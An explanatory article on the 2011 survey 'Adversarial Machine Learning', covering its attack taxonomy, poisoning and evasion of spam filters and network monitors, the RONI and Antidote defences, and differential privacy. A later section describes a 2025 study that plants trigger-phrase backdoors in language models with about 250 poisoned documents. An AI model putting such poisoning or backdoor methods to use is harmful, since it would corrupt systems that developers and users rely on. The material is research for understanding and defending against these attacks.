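# "Adversarial Machine Learning" (2011), the survey by Huang, Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar

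## What is the 2011 survey, and how did it define the field?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how opponents attack machine learning systems and how to defend against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) is an early survey of the subject. In it, Huang, Joseph and colleagues called the subject "an emerging field of study" and sorted the known attacks into a single scheme. The paper appeared in the proceedings of AISec (pages 43 to 58), a workshop on security and artificial intelligence that the computing society ACM held in Chicago on 21 October 2011. Ling Huang worked at Intel Labs Berkeley, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar at UC Berkeley, Blaine Nelson at the University of Tübingen and Benjamin Rubinstein at Microsoft Research.

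The survey grew out of Tygar's invited talk at AISec 2010 on Berkeley's SecML project. Rubinstein (2011), in *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*, presents it as an invited paper, alongside the seven research papers and three position papers that the committee chose from 18 submissions. The abstract of another Tygar talk, in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, gives an idea of the Berkeley group's work: a classification of attacks, successful attacks on a spam filter and a network monitor, a sturdier replacement for the monitor, and some theory about evading classifiers. That list omits privacy, which takes up a whole section of the survey. The survey was written from within one research programme, and both of its detailed case studies are its authors' own earlier experiments.

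### Training, classifiers and errors

Most of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from a spam filter. Its developer gives a learning algorithm a collection of emails, each labeled spam or legitimate. During training, the algorithm searches for features that separate the two groups, such as particular words, and produces a classifier, a rule that labels any new message as spam or legitimate.

By convention, the harmful class is called "positive". A false negative is therefore a spam message that the filter classifies as harmless, and a false positive is a legitimate message that it flags as spam.

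Spammers change their wording and ordinary people change what they write about, so the owner of a spam filter has to retrain it regularly on recent mail. This means that anyone who can email the owner may be able to add to the training data.

### Where the scheme came from

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the scheme five years before the survey. Its running example was different: an intrusion detection system, software that watches a network for break-ins. Nelson's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes how the question of security arose. Nelson had first trained neural networks to recognise landmines and tested them only on known designs, without considering that a landmine maker might redesign the device to escape detection. At Berkeley he then helped build a system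 that learned to spot machines infected with email viruses. Because virus writers adapt, the team began to doubt how long their detector would stay secure.

The 2006 paper called its defences speculative, but it included one exact calculation of the effort an attack requires. The detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its past data and treats anything outside as abnormal. It retrains on every point it has accepted and never discards any. An attacker who wants an abnormal point accepted can drag the sphere towards it by repeatedly placing points on the sphere's edge. If *N* honest points support the sphere at the start, moving it by *D* radii takes at least *N*(e^*D* − 1) attack points. Moving it three radii therefore takes about 19 times as many points as the detector began with. The model is very simple, but later work followed it in measuring security by the attacker's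 effort.

In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues turned the scheme into a journal article, with worked spam examples, a review of published attacks and a formal game between attacker and defender. Later that year Nelson revised the notation and added two models of the attacker, one who can change a few data points without limit and one who can change any number of points by a limited amount. Huang and colleagues reused much of this material, often word for word. Their main change to the scheme was to make privacy a third kind of security violation. Barreno and colleagues had noted in 2006 that an adversary might infer confidential facts about the training set from a classifier's decision boundary, but they had not given such leaks a separate category.

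### Two definitions of the field

"Adversarial Machine Learning" defines the field twice in its first two pages, first as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent". Under this definition, the field is studied from the defender's point of view, and attacks matter only because a designer has to anticipate them. Huang and colleagues compare security to chess, where a player must have a strategy and also foresee the opponent's reply.

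The second definition again includes the design of algorithms that resist attack. It also includes the study of the "capabilities and limitations of attackers", which makes attackers a subject of research in their own right.

The second definition fits the paper better. Most of its pages on spam filters and network monitors concern what an attacker can alter, what he knows and how much damage follows, and Huang et al. concede that nobody had yet proposed a proven defence against evasion. The two halves also overlap, because a proof that every attacker needs an impractical number of tries to get past a classifier would itself be a security guarantee. The conclusion offers a third, looser definition, in which the field brings the "Byzantine" to machine learning. In distributed computing, a Byzantine component may behave in any way, including maliciously.

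### Stationarity

Behind all of this lies one assumption, stationarity, which holds that the training data and the later data come from the same distribution. Its importance shows in the way a typical learning algorithm works. In the notation of the 2010 article by Barreno and colleagues, the algorithm looks for the classifier

*f*\* = argmin over *f* of Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*)

Here *x* is a message, *y* its true label and *f*(*x*) the label the classifier gives it. The loss ℓ penalises wrong labels, and the sum runs over the training messages. The term ρ penalises complicated rules, so that the classifier does not just memorise its examples, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

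The sum covers past mail, while the owner cares about future mail. Assuming stationarity justifies using one as a stand-in for the other. Suppose a filter misses one spam message in a hundred when the spam resembles last month's. A spammer who works out what the missed messages look like can send only those, and the unchanged filter will then miss nearly all of that spammer's mail. An attacker with access to the training data can also break the assumption by making past mail unrepresentative of future mail.

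Huang and colleagues call violations of stationarity "the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms", and regard resistance to them as central to secure learning. They add that data often drift even without an attacker, which is why retraining is necessary. A designer can choose a method that assumes less about the data, but it may be less efficient and need more examples.

The claim is convincing for misclassification, but it does not cover privacy violations, the category that Huang et al. had just added. Someone can query a classifier to learn about the people in its training data without changing either distribution, and every prediction may stay correct while private information leaks.

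### The three axes

Huang and colleagues classify an attack by three properties.

The first is influence. A causative attack, which most authors now call poisoning, influences the training data. An exploratory attack targets the trained classifier without influencing its training.

The second way the survey classifies attacks is by the security violation they cause. An integrity violation lets harmful inputs through, an availability violation causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable, and a privacy violation reveals confidential information.

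The third axis is specificity, which runs from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks on any input in a broad class. The authors treat it as a continuous spectrum. For example, a spammer who wants to deliver one particular advertisement is at the targeted end, and a spammer who will accept any advertisement that gets through is at the indiscriminate end.

Influence and violation together give six combinations. The first four examples below come from the 2010 article by Barreno and colleagues. That article has no privacy category, so the last two apply the 2011 definition to an invented company's spam filter.

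- Causative integrity: A spammer prepares the ground for a future campaign by sending harmless-looking mail that contains the same words. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" use the same nine distinct words, so a filter that only checks which words are present cannot tell them apart. If it learns that the second message is legitimate, it will be inclined to pass the first. The owner must retrain the filter before the campaign starts, and words with a strong spam history, such as "Viagra", are harder to launder.
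- Causative availability: An attacker sends spam padded with ordinary vocabulary. After retraining, the filter associates those ordinary words with spam and begins to block normal mail.
- Exploratory integrity: A spammer disguises a message, for instance by replacing typical spam words with less common synonyms. The disguise has a price, since a garbled advertisement sells less.
- Exploratory availability: An attacker sends out a huge spam campaign with the victim's address as the sender. Bounce messages, holiday replies and angry complaints then bury the victim's real mail.
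- Exploratory privacy: An outsider sends the company's filter pairs of test messages that differ only in the name of a rumoured project. If the name makes a message look more legitimate, it probably occurs in the company's private mail.
- Causative privacy: The same outsider sends spam containing the project name and watches how much of it the filter must train on before it turns against the name. A word with a long legitimate history shifts slowly, so the delay gives away how often employees use it.

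Some combinations are more common than others. Huang and colleagues note that spammers' real attacks on working filters tend to be exploratory integrity attacks. Exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system were rare, and Barreno and colleagues suspected in 2010 that an attacker who wants to cause a breakdown but cannot touch the training data has easier ways to do it. Their own example supports this, because the bounces and complaints are not spam, so a filter that delivers them has made no mistake. They also suggest an attack that does involve the filter, in which the attacker sends many emails with images so that slow image analysis delays everything else.

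Two of the definitions in the 2011 paper are looser than they should be. The paper lists its categories, mostly in the 2006 wording, then explains them again in the paragraphs that follow, mostly in the 2010 wording. The two versions do not quite agree.

One difference between the list and the explanatory paragraph concerns exploratory attacks. According to the list, these attacks use techniques such as probing "to discover information" about the classifier or its training data. Yet the section on exploratory attacks is almost entirely about evasion, which means changing a harmful input so that a trained classifier accepts it. A spammer who adds some innocent words to a message and sends it without ever checking the result has attempted evasion but discovered nothing. The explanatory paragraph covers this case because it requires only that the attacker send new inputs without influencing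 the classifier. The list's narrow wording caused fewer problems in 2006, before privacy became a category. After that, an attack defined by discovering facts about the training data was hard to tell from a privacy violation, and the first two axes were no longer cleanly separate. It is better to read "exploratory" as covering every attack that leaves training alone.

The other concerns availability. In the list, an availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless, but in the paragraph it causes only false positives, which block legitimate inputs. If an attack made a filter pass every message, including spam, the filter would be useless but would produce no false positives, so the paragraph's definition would make the attack an integrity violation. The authors' experiments follow the narrower meaning. When they attack the availability of a spam filter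 called SpamBayes, they count the legitimate messages that it fails to deliver as legitimate.

### The game between attacker and defender

Huang and colleagues then describe the contest as a game with four steps.

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*.
2. The attacker, who may know *H*, chooses two procedures: *A*(train) for tampering with the training data and *A*(eval) for tampering with the data that the classifier will face later.
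3. The defender collects a training set *D*(train), including whatever *A*(train) has contributed, and runs *H* on it to obtain a classifier *f*.
4. The classifier meets a second set, *D*(eval), which *A*(eval) has shaped, and the players compare its prediction *f*(*x*) with the true label *y* for each item.

The defender wants an *H* that predicts well whatever the attacker does, and the attacker wants it to predict poorly. "Adversarial Machine Learning" deliberately orders the moves in the attacker's favour. It follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, and advises designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm.

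An attack's influence determines which procedures the attacker can use. In an exploratory attack, the attacker cannot use *A*(train), and so can change *D*(eval) but not *f*. The spammer who swaps in synonyms is an example. In a causative attack, the attacker may use both procedures. The watch seller uses *A*(train) to send the harmless messages and *A*(eval) to send the advertisement, and succeeds if *f* labels the advertisement legitimate. Some causative attackers can use only *A*(train). For example, someone who wants a filter to block a victim's normal mail can corrupt the training set but cannot change what the victim's friends will send.

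The other two axes describe which errors the attacker wants. An integrity attacker wants false negatives, while an availability attacker wants both false negatives and false positives. A targeted attacker cares about the predictions on a few items, while an indiscriminate attacker cares about those on a broad range.

This version is simpler than the one from 2010, in which Barreno and colleagues defined separate games for exploratory and causative attacks. In those games, the attacker's evaluation procedure took the training data and the finished classifier as inputs, though how much of either a real attacker could see depended on the setting. The procedure could therefore include querying the classifier and adjusting the attack to its answers. The 2010 games also scored the outcome with a cost function, so that one false negative could matter more than another. The 2011 steps leave out both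 the queries and the costs, although the paper's theory of evasion depends on them.

The game fits privacy attacks worst, because step 4 scores the players only by comparing predictions with true labels. An attacker who extracts a confidential record from a classifier that makes no mistakes would therefore score nothing.

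## How can an attacker corrupt what a model learns?

Huang and colleagues explain causative attacks, or poisoning, mainly through two of their own experiments. In one, poisoned emails make a spam filter block legitimate mail. In the other, extra network traffic makes a monitoring system miss a later attack.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes is a spam filter whose source code is public. It breaks each email into tokens, such as words and parts of web addresses, and records which tokens are present but not how often each occurs. During training it gives every token *w* a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), set out the calculation, which starts from

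*P*(*w*) = *s*(*w*) / (*s*(*w*) + *h*(*w*))

Here *s*(*w*) is the fraction of the training spam that contains the token, and *h*(*w*) is the fraction of the legitimate training mail that contains it. A token that occurs in only one email would get an extreme score of 0 or 1, so SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare tokens towards 0.5. With the default settings, the final score is

*f*(*w*) = (0.5 + *n*(*w*)*P*(*w*)) / (1 + *n*(*w*))

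where *n*(*w*) is the number of training emails that contain the token.

To classify a new message, SpamBayes selects up to 150 of the message's tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a statistical test that pools independent pieces of evidence. For *k* tokens, it computes −2 Σ log *f*(*w*) and finds the probability *H* that a chi-square variable with 2*k* degrees of freedom exceeds that value. *H* is close to 1 when the tokens look like spam. The same calculation with 1 − *f*(*w*) gives *S*, which is close to 1 when they look legitimate. The message's score is (1 + *H* − *S*)/2. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

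An attacker can shift a spam filter's score for a rare word more easily than its score for a common one. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. A rare word that occurs in one legitimate message and no spam has a spam score of 0.25. A common word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages has a score of 0.20. If an attacker sends 101 spam emails containing both words, the rare word's score rises to 0.99, while the common word's rises only to 0.23.

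Most emails contain several rare words, so an attacker who poisons thousands of rare words at once will affect most of the victim's mail, even though any one of those words is unlikely to appear in the next email. SpamBayes makes this easy because it scores each token separately, so adding a word to an attack email doesn't weaken the effect of the words already there.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

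Nelson and colleagues built two attacks that exploit this weakness. They assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of an email but cannot choose its headers, and that the victim always trains on the attack emails with the label spam. The second assumption is reasonable because the emails are in fact spam, so labeling them correctly offers no protection.

The dictionary attack is an indiscriminate attack in which each email contains a huge number of different words. The attacker hopes that the victim will lose so much legitimate mail that he turns off the filter and sees all the spam. One version used the 98,568 words in the Aspell English dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words in a collection of postings from Usenet, an online discussion system, which include slang and misspellings. The researchers also simulated an "optimal" attack containing every possible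 token.

The test mail came from a public collection of 92,189 emails, built around the mail of the energy company Enron. In the main experiment, the training set began with 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When 101 attack emails were added, making up 1% of the enlarged set, the Usenet version of the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages as spam or unsure. In the fuller experiments of his thesis, Nelson obtained 37% for the Usenet attack, 18% for Aspell and 96% for the optimal attack.

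The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the emails were very long. When the Aspell attack made up 2% of the messages, or 204 emails, it contained seven times as many tokens as the whole original training set. A filter could refuse to train on very long messages, but Nelson points out that the attacker could then spread the dictionary over a larger number of shorter emails.

The focused attack targets one legitimate email that the attacker expects the victim to receive. For example, a dishonest contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid might send the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. By the time the bid arrives, the filter has learned to treat those words as signs of spam.

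The attacker's success here depends on how well he can guess the target email's wording. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 target emails at random and used a training set of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper describes 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but they are 6%.) With 100 attack emails and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the attack made the filter misclassify the target 32% of the time.

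The attack succeeded much more often in Nelson's later version of the experiment. When the attacker added 101 emails containing exactly half of the target's tokens to a training set of 10,000, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Nelson considers this the more accurate test, but he excluded targets of 100 tokens or fewer, so the result may not hold for short messages.

Both attacks violate availability. Huang et al. rejected integrity attacks on SpamBayes as unrealistic, because the attacker would need users to label his emails as legitimate, and people rarely make that mistake with spam. But Nelson had tried one in his thesis. His "pseudospam" emails combined harmless text with the kind of headers that the attacker's real spam would carry later. When pseudospam labeled as legitimate made up about 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified more than 80% of the later spam,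 compared with about 10% before the attack. The attack is therefore a real danger wherever users are careless about labeling harmless-looking junk. Huang et al. add that some users of web-based mail services may mislabel messages on purpose.

### Shifting a network monitor's picture of normal traffic

The second experiment is an integrity attack. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector of unusual traffic surges in a backbone network, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between regions. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with more traffic than it can handle, can cause such surges.

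The researchers used traffic records from Abilene, an American backbone network. Every five minutes the detector receives the volume of traffic on 54 links, which it treats as a point *x* in a space with 54 dimensions. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. In Abilene, four directions account for most of the variation, because a few large flows of traffic dominate the network. The detector regards movement in those directions as normal and examines what is left over:

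*r* = (*I* − *VV*ᵀ)(*x* − *c*)

In this formula, *c* is the average measurement, *I* is the identity matrix and the columns of *V* are the four main directions. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of *r* exceeds a threshold.

PCA cannot distinguish natural variation in traffic from variation added by an attacker. An attacker who plans to flood a certain route can send useless traffic, called chaff, along it while the detector is collecting training data. This makes traffic on the route vary more, so one of the "normal" directions tilts towards it. When the real flood comes, more of it lies in the normal directions and less remains in *r*.

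How well this works depends on when the attacker sends the chaff. An uninformed attacker sends it at random times. A locally informed attacker can see the traffic on the link where he adds chaff. He adds it only when that traffic is above average, and adds more the higher the traffic gets, which exaggerates the peaks and increases the variance efficiently. A globally informed attacker knows the present and future traffic on every link, which is impossible in practice but gives an idea of the worst case.

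Without poisoning, 3.67% of the simulated floods escaped detection. Rubinstein and colleagues found that a locally informed attacker could raise this to 28% with chaff that increased mean link traffic by 10%. The globally informed attacker reached 38% with the same increase in traffic. The researchers point out that an attacker who fails can try again in the next five-minute window. Every failed attempt raises an alarm, however. The researchers ran the test on the two weeks in which the detector missed the fewest attacks, so the nearly eightfold rise to 28% might be smaller in an ordinary week.

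An attacker can do better by exploiting retraining over several weeks. Each week the detector is retrained on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it flagged as abnormal. In a Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The chaff that gets through makes the next week's detector more tolerant, which lets more chaff through. When the chaff made traffic on the attacked links grow by 5% a week, the evasion rate reached 50% after three weeks. A one-week attack needs to raise traffic by about 18% to reach the same rate. At 15% growth a week, the evasion rate passed 70% in three weeks.

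These gradual attacks used simulated traffic. Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady, simulated traffic is an easy case for PCA, so failure there is strong evidence against it. That seems right, although the inconsistent results on real traffic also suggest that an operator could not have relied on this detector anyway.

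This result contrasts with the one for the sphere-shaped detector of 2006, which never discarded old data, so shifting it took an attacker exponentially growing effort. The PCA detector discards data older than a week, which helps the attacker. But Huang and colleagues note that a detector that keeps all its data also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. They describe secure retraining as an open problem.

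### What the attacker can change, and what he knows

The two experiments correspond to the two models of the attacker in Nelson's thesis. The spam attacks follow the insertion model, in which the attacker completely controls a few data points. The network attack follows the alteration model, in which the attacker slightly changes many or all of the points. The network attacker cannot insert a point of his own because each point covers a five-minute period and includes everyone else's traffic too.

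Huang and colleagues use this distinction to decide how to measure the effort an attack requires. They count the points it needs under the insertion model and add up the sizes of the changes under the alteration model.

The form of the data also affects how many features an attacker has to change. SpamBayes has an almost unlimited number of features, but each records only whether a token is present and gives the attacker little power, so he has to use thousands of them. The network detector has only 54 features, but each is a traffic volume that can rise a long way, up to the physical capacity of the link, so changing a few is enough. The researchers also ruled out deleting other people's traffic or falsifying traffic reports, since an attacker who wants to stay hidden would avoid both.

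Huang and colleagues separately consider what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, the features and the data. They treat the algorithm as known, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle. They are wary of relying on secret features, because many systems use the same standard ones and an attacker may be able to approximate the rest. Expecting the data to stay partly secret is more reasonable, since organisations often protect it separately. Assuming that the attacker knows everything would be too pessimistic, as he could then reconstruct the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack.

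Huang and colleagues vary the attacker's knowledge of the data and measure how much it helps. In Nelson's spam experiments, an attack using only the 25,000 most common Usenet words made the filter misclassify 19% of legitimate mail, about the same as the Aspell attack, which used almost four times as many words. Knowing how people write therefore let the attacker use much shorter emails. In the network experiment, watching even a single link made the attack considerably stronger than adding chaff at random.

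### Removing bad data and resisting it

A defender can try to remove poisoned data before training, or choose a learning method that poisoned data cannot easily distort. The Berkeley group tried the first approach on SpamBayes and the second on the network detector.

Huang et al. designed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) for the SpamBayes spam filter. It tests each new email before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one classifier on a small sample of existing mail and another on the same sample plus the new email. Both classifiers then label a quiz set of messages whose true labels the defender knows. If the new email causes substantially more mistakes, the defender discards it.

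In the 2008 trial by Nelson and colleagues, RONI rejected every dictionary attack email. With quiz sets of 50 messages, each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two.

Huang and colleagues go on to report that RONI reduced the correct classification of legitimate mail from 98% to 95% and improved that of spam from 80% to 87%. These figures are easy to misread, because they come straight after the results on dictionary attacks. Nelson's thesis shows that he measured them with no attack present. They describe the price of using RONI in peacetime, when it throws away about 3% of honest training mail. The thesis also gives the results under attack, for training sets of about 1,000 messages:

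| Condition | Legitimate mail correctly classified | Spam correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, without RONI | 98% | 80% |
| No attack, with RONI | 95% | 87% |
| 1% Usenet attack, without RONI | 47% | 99% |
| 1% Usenet attack, with RONI | 95% | 87% |

It is worth losing three percentage points to avoid losing fifty, especially as most of the additional errors are "unsure" labels. Nelson suggests that spam detection improved because training on some honest emails does the filter more harm than good.

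RONI did far worse against the focused attack. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, RONI caught only 25% of the attack emails, and 79% of the targets still ended up as spam or unsure. A focused attack affects how the filter classifies one future message, and the quiz set is unlikely to contain anything similar. RONI also takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to train several classifiers for every email, and it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam.

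For the network, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced PCA with Antidote, a detector built on robust statistics, the branch of statistics that limits the influence of extreme values. PCA looks for the directions with the greatest variance, and variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme points can dominate it. Antidote instead measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which is proportional to

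median of |*r*ᵢ − median(*r*)|

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a median of 3, and their median distance from it is 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 500, both values stay the same, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 222. Antidote uses an existing algorithm called PCA-Grid to search for directions in which the median distance is large. It also sets its alarm threshold from medians and assumes a distribution in which large deviations are more common than in a bell curve.

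Nelson reports that, for any given amount of chaff, the attacker evaded Antidote about half as often as PCA. Antidote was very slightly worse than PCA on clean data but already better when chaff raised traffic by 5%. When chaff raised traffic by 20%, PCA was close to random guessing.

This evidence has a serious gap. The globally informed attack was the strongest against PCA and the weakest against Antidote, but the researchers had designed it to defeat PCA. Kerckhoffs' principle implies that they should also have tested an attacker who knew about Antidote and planned for it. Random chaff, which does not depend on the details of the detector, suggests what such an attacker might do. It remained as effective as before because it shifted about half of the data points by the same amount. Robust statistics work best when most of the data are clean, but the alteration model allows an attacker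 to change all of them.

### From spam filters to language models

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) extended this work to support vector machines, a widely used kind of classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. It adopted the term "poisoning" for causative attacks that inject crafted points into the training data. It argued that these attacks are a practical concern because, although an attacker can seldom edit an existing training database, he can leave examples in the public sources where security companies often collect new malware. It also stated that earlier researchers had poisoned only simple anomaly detectors, but this overlooks the SpamBayes experiments of 2008.

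Large language models depend even more heavily on data from strangers, because developers train them on text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied how much of that text an attacker would need to control. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and gave larger models proportionally more text, as is common practice.

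The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 such documents and trained 72 models in all.

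Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about the same. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would mean about 260 million poisoned tokens, whereas 250 documents contain about 420,000.

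Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

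These results suggest that the number of poisoned documents is a better measure than their share, at least for backdoors. For SpamBayes, the share seems to be the better measure. Nelson found that poisoning the same percentage of emails did similar damage to training sets of 2,000 and 10,000 messages, so corrupting the larger set took about five times as many attack emails.

The SpamBayes formula offers a likely explanation. When legitimate mail already uses a word, the attacker has to outweigh the evidence that the word is legitimate, and that evidence grows with the training set. But if a word never occurs in clean mail, *P*(*w*) is 1 and the final score depends only on the number of attack emails. Four of them give the word a score of 0.9 whether the filter has trained on a thousand messages or a million. A backdoor trigger resembles such a word because nothing in the clean documents contradicts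 it. An attacker who wants to change how a model treats ordinary inputs has to overcome contradicting evidence, and so will probably need more poison as the training set grows.

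## How can an attacker evade a trained model or extract private data from it?

An attacker who cannot change the training data can still send inputs to the finished model and study its outputs. By 2011 researchers had studied evasion more than any other kind of attack. Huang and colleagues describe intrusion detectors that look for unusual sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. These detectors check only a few calls at a time, so attackers rewrote known exploits until every short sequence also occurred in normal use. Spam filters could also be evaded. At a 2004 conference, John Graham-Cumming showed how a spammer could use a second filter, guided by feedback from the first, to find words that help a message get through.

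Disguises like these have drawbacks for the attacker. The theory of evasion studies how far an attacker can limit those drawbacks and still get past a classifier, and how many attempts it takes to find out.

### Near-optimal evasion

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek posed the problem of near-optimal evasion in 2005. The attacker has an ideal input *x*\*, which the classifier blocks, and knows at least one input that it accepts. He can also submit test inputs and see whether the classifier accepts them. A spammer, for example, can open an account with a public email service and send messages to it. The attacker's goal is to find, with few queries, an accepted input that is almost as good for him as the best one.

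The simplest cost adds up the changes to each feature:

*A*(*x*) = Σ *c*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ\*|

The weight *c*ᵢ is high for features that the attacker is reluctant to change, such as the link to his shop. If *m* is the lowest cost of any accepted input, the attacker wants an accepted *x* with *A*(*x*) ≤ (1 + τ)*m*. A tolerance τ of 0.1 means paying at most 10% more than necessary. (The original papers call the tolerance ε, a letter that has a different meaning in privacy research.)

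The attacker's basic tool is bisection, which tests the point halfway between a blocked input and an accepted one. If the classifier blocks this midpoint, it replaces the blocked input; otherwise, it replaces the accepted one. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries narrow it 1,024-fold. This finds the edge of the blocked region along one line, but a smaller change in another direction may also evade the classifier.

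Lowd and Meek evaded linear classifiers by reconstructing the whole decision boundary and then calculating which point beyond it would change the attacker's original input least. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that an attacker can skip the reconstruction if the classifier divides the possible inputs into two regions, at least one of them convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These convex-inducing classifiers include linear classifiers, sphere-shaped detectors and network monitors based on PCA. The Berkeley group had already poisoned detectors of the last two kinds.

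The number of queries needed to reconstruct a general convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features. Direct search takes fewer queries because the attacker wants only one good point and doesn't need to learn most of the boundary.

Suppose the blocked region is convex. With *d* features, the inputs that cost at most *C* form a diamond around *x*\* with 2*d* corners, each of which differs from *x*\* in a single feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, it blocks the whole diamond, because the blocked region is convex, so the minimum cost must be above *C*. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has found an evasion that costs *C*. He therefore needs at most 2*d* queries to learn whether to try a higher or a lower cost, and he can narrow down the minimum cost by binary search.

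For example, suppose there are 100 features and the attacker's first accepted input costs 1,024 times as much as a known lower limit on *m*. Getting within 10% of the minimum takes seven rounds of bisection, or at most 1,400 queries. Each round uses a geometric mean because the target is a ratio. A refined version of the search needs on the order of *L* + *d*√*L* queries, where *L* is the number of rounds. Nelson and colleagues also proved that every method needs at least the larger of *d* and *L* queries in the worst case, so their refined search is close to the best possible.

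The search is much harder when the accepted region is the convex one, as it is for many anomaly detectors. The accepted region may then touch the diamond between the diamond's corners, so the attacker instead takes random walks through the region to estimate its centre, and repeatedly cuts away about a third of what remains. This takes roughly *d*⁵ queries, which would be about 459 million for the network monitor with 54 features. Since each of the monitor's measurements covers five minutes, the attack would last more than 4,000 years. This estimate is rough because the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, but it shows that a theoretically efficient algorithm can be impractical.

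How the attacker measures cost matters just as much. If he uses Euclidean distance and the blocked region is convex, every method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. With 100 features and a tolerance of 10%, that means at least about 10³⁷ queries.

Huang and colleagues regard such lower bounds as "significant evidence of effective security". This is too generous, because the bound applies only to an attacker who insists on a cost within 10% of the minimum. In the same example, the 1,400-query search would guarantee an evasion within about eleven times the minimum Euclidean cost, which may be good enough. A page later, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker can stop as soon as he finds an input with a low enough cost. They suggest measuring how far an attacker can reduce his cost with a fixed number of queries.

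Other practical limits help the defender. The theory assumes the attacker can query any combination of feature values, but a spammer has to send an actual email. He may not know how to write one that produces the features he wants, and for some combinations no such email exists. A filter may also have hundreds of thousands of word features, in which case even one query per feature is too many.

### Why privacy needed a category of its own

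The 2006 scheme covered only violations that cause errors. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations because an attacker can probe a released statistic or classifier for facts about the training data. An attacker who supplies some of that data may also be able to manipulate the model so that it reveals the rest.

Huang and colleagues needed a way to measure how much private data a model leaks. Older definitions of privacy, such as k-anonymity, concern the form of the data. K-anonymity requires each published record to look the same as several others. Huang and colleagues prefer differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006. It limits what the output can reveal about any one person.

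In this definition a mechanism *M* is a randomised procedure that takes a database and releases an answer, such as an average or a trained classifier. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one row. The mechanism is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring databases *D*₁ and *D*₂ and every possible answer *t*,

log( Pr(*M*(*D*₁) = *t*) / Pr(*M*(*D*₂) = *t*) ) ≤ ε

A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's row makes any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely. If an attacker thinks someone's secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a single answer can raise his confidence in the right value from 50% to at most 52.5%.

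The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity of the calculation divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that the exact answer can change when one row changes.

### Can an attacker learn the last row?

Huang and colleagues consider how differential privacy holds up against an attacker who knows all but the last of a database's *n* rows and has unlimited computing power. For each possible value of the missing row, he simulates the privacy mechanism and works out how its answers would be distributed. He then queries the real mechanism many times and picks the value that best fits the answers. They claim that he cannot learn anything more about the row as long as the number of queries grows more slowly than *n*.

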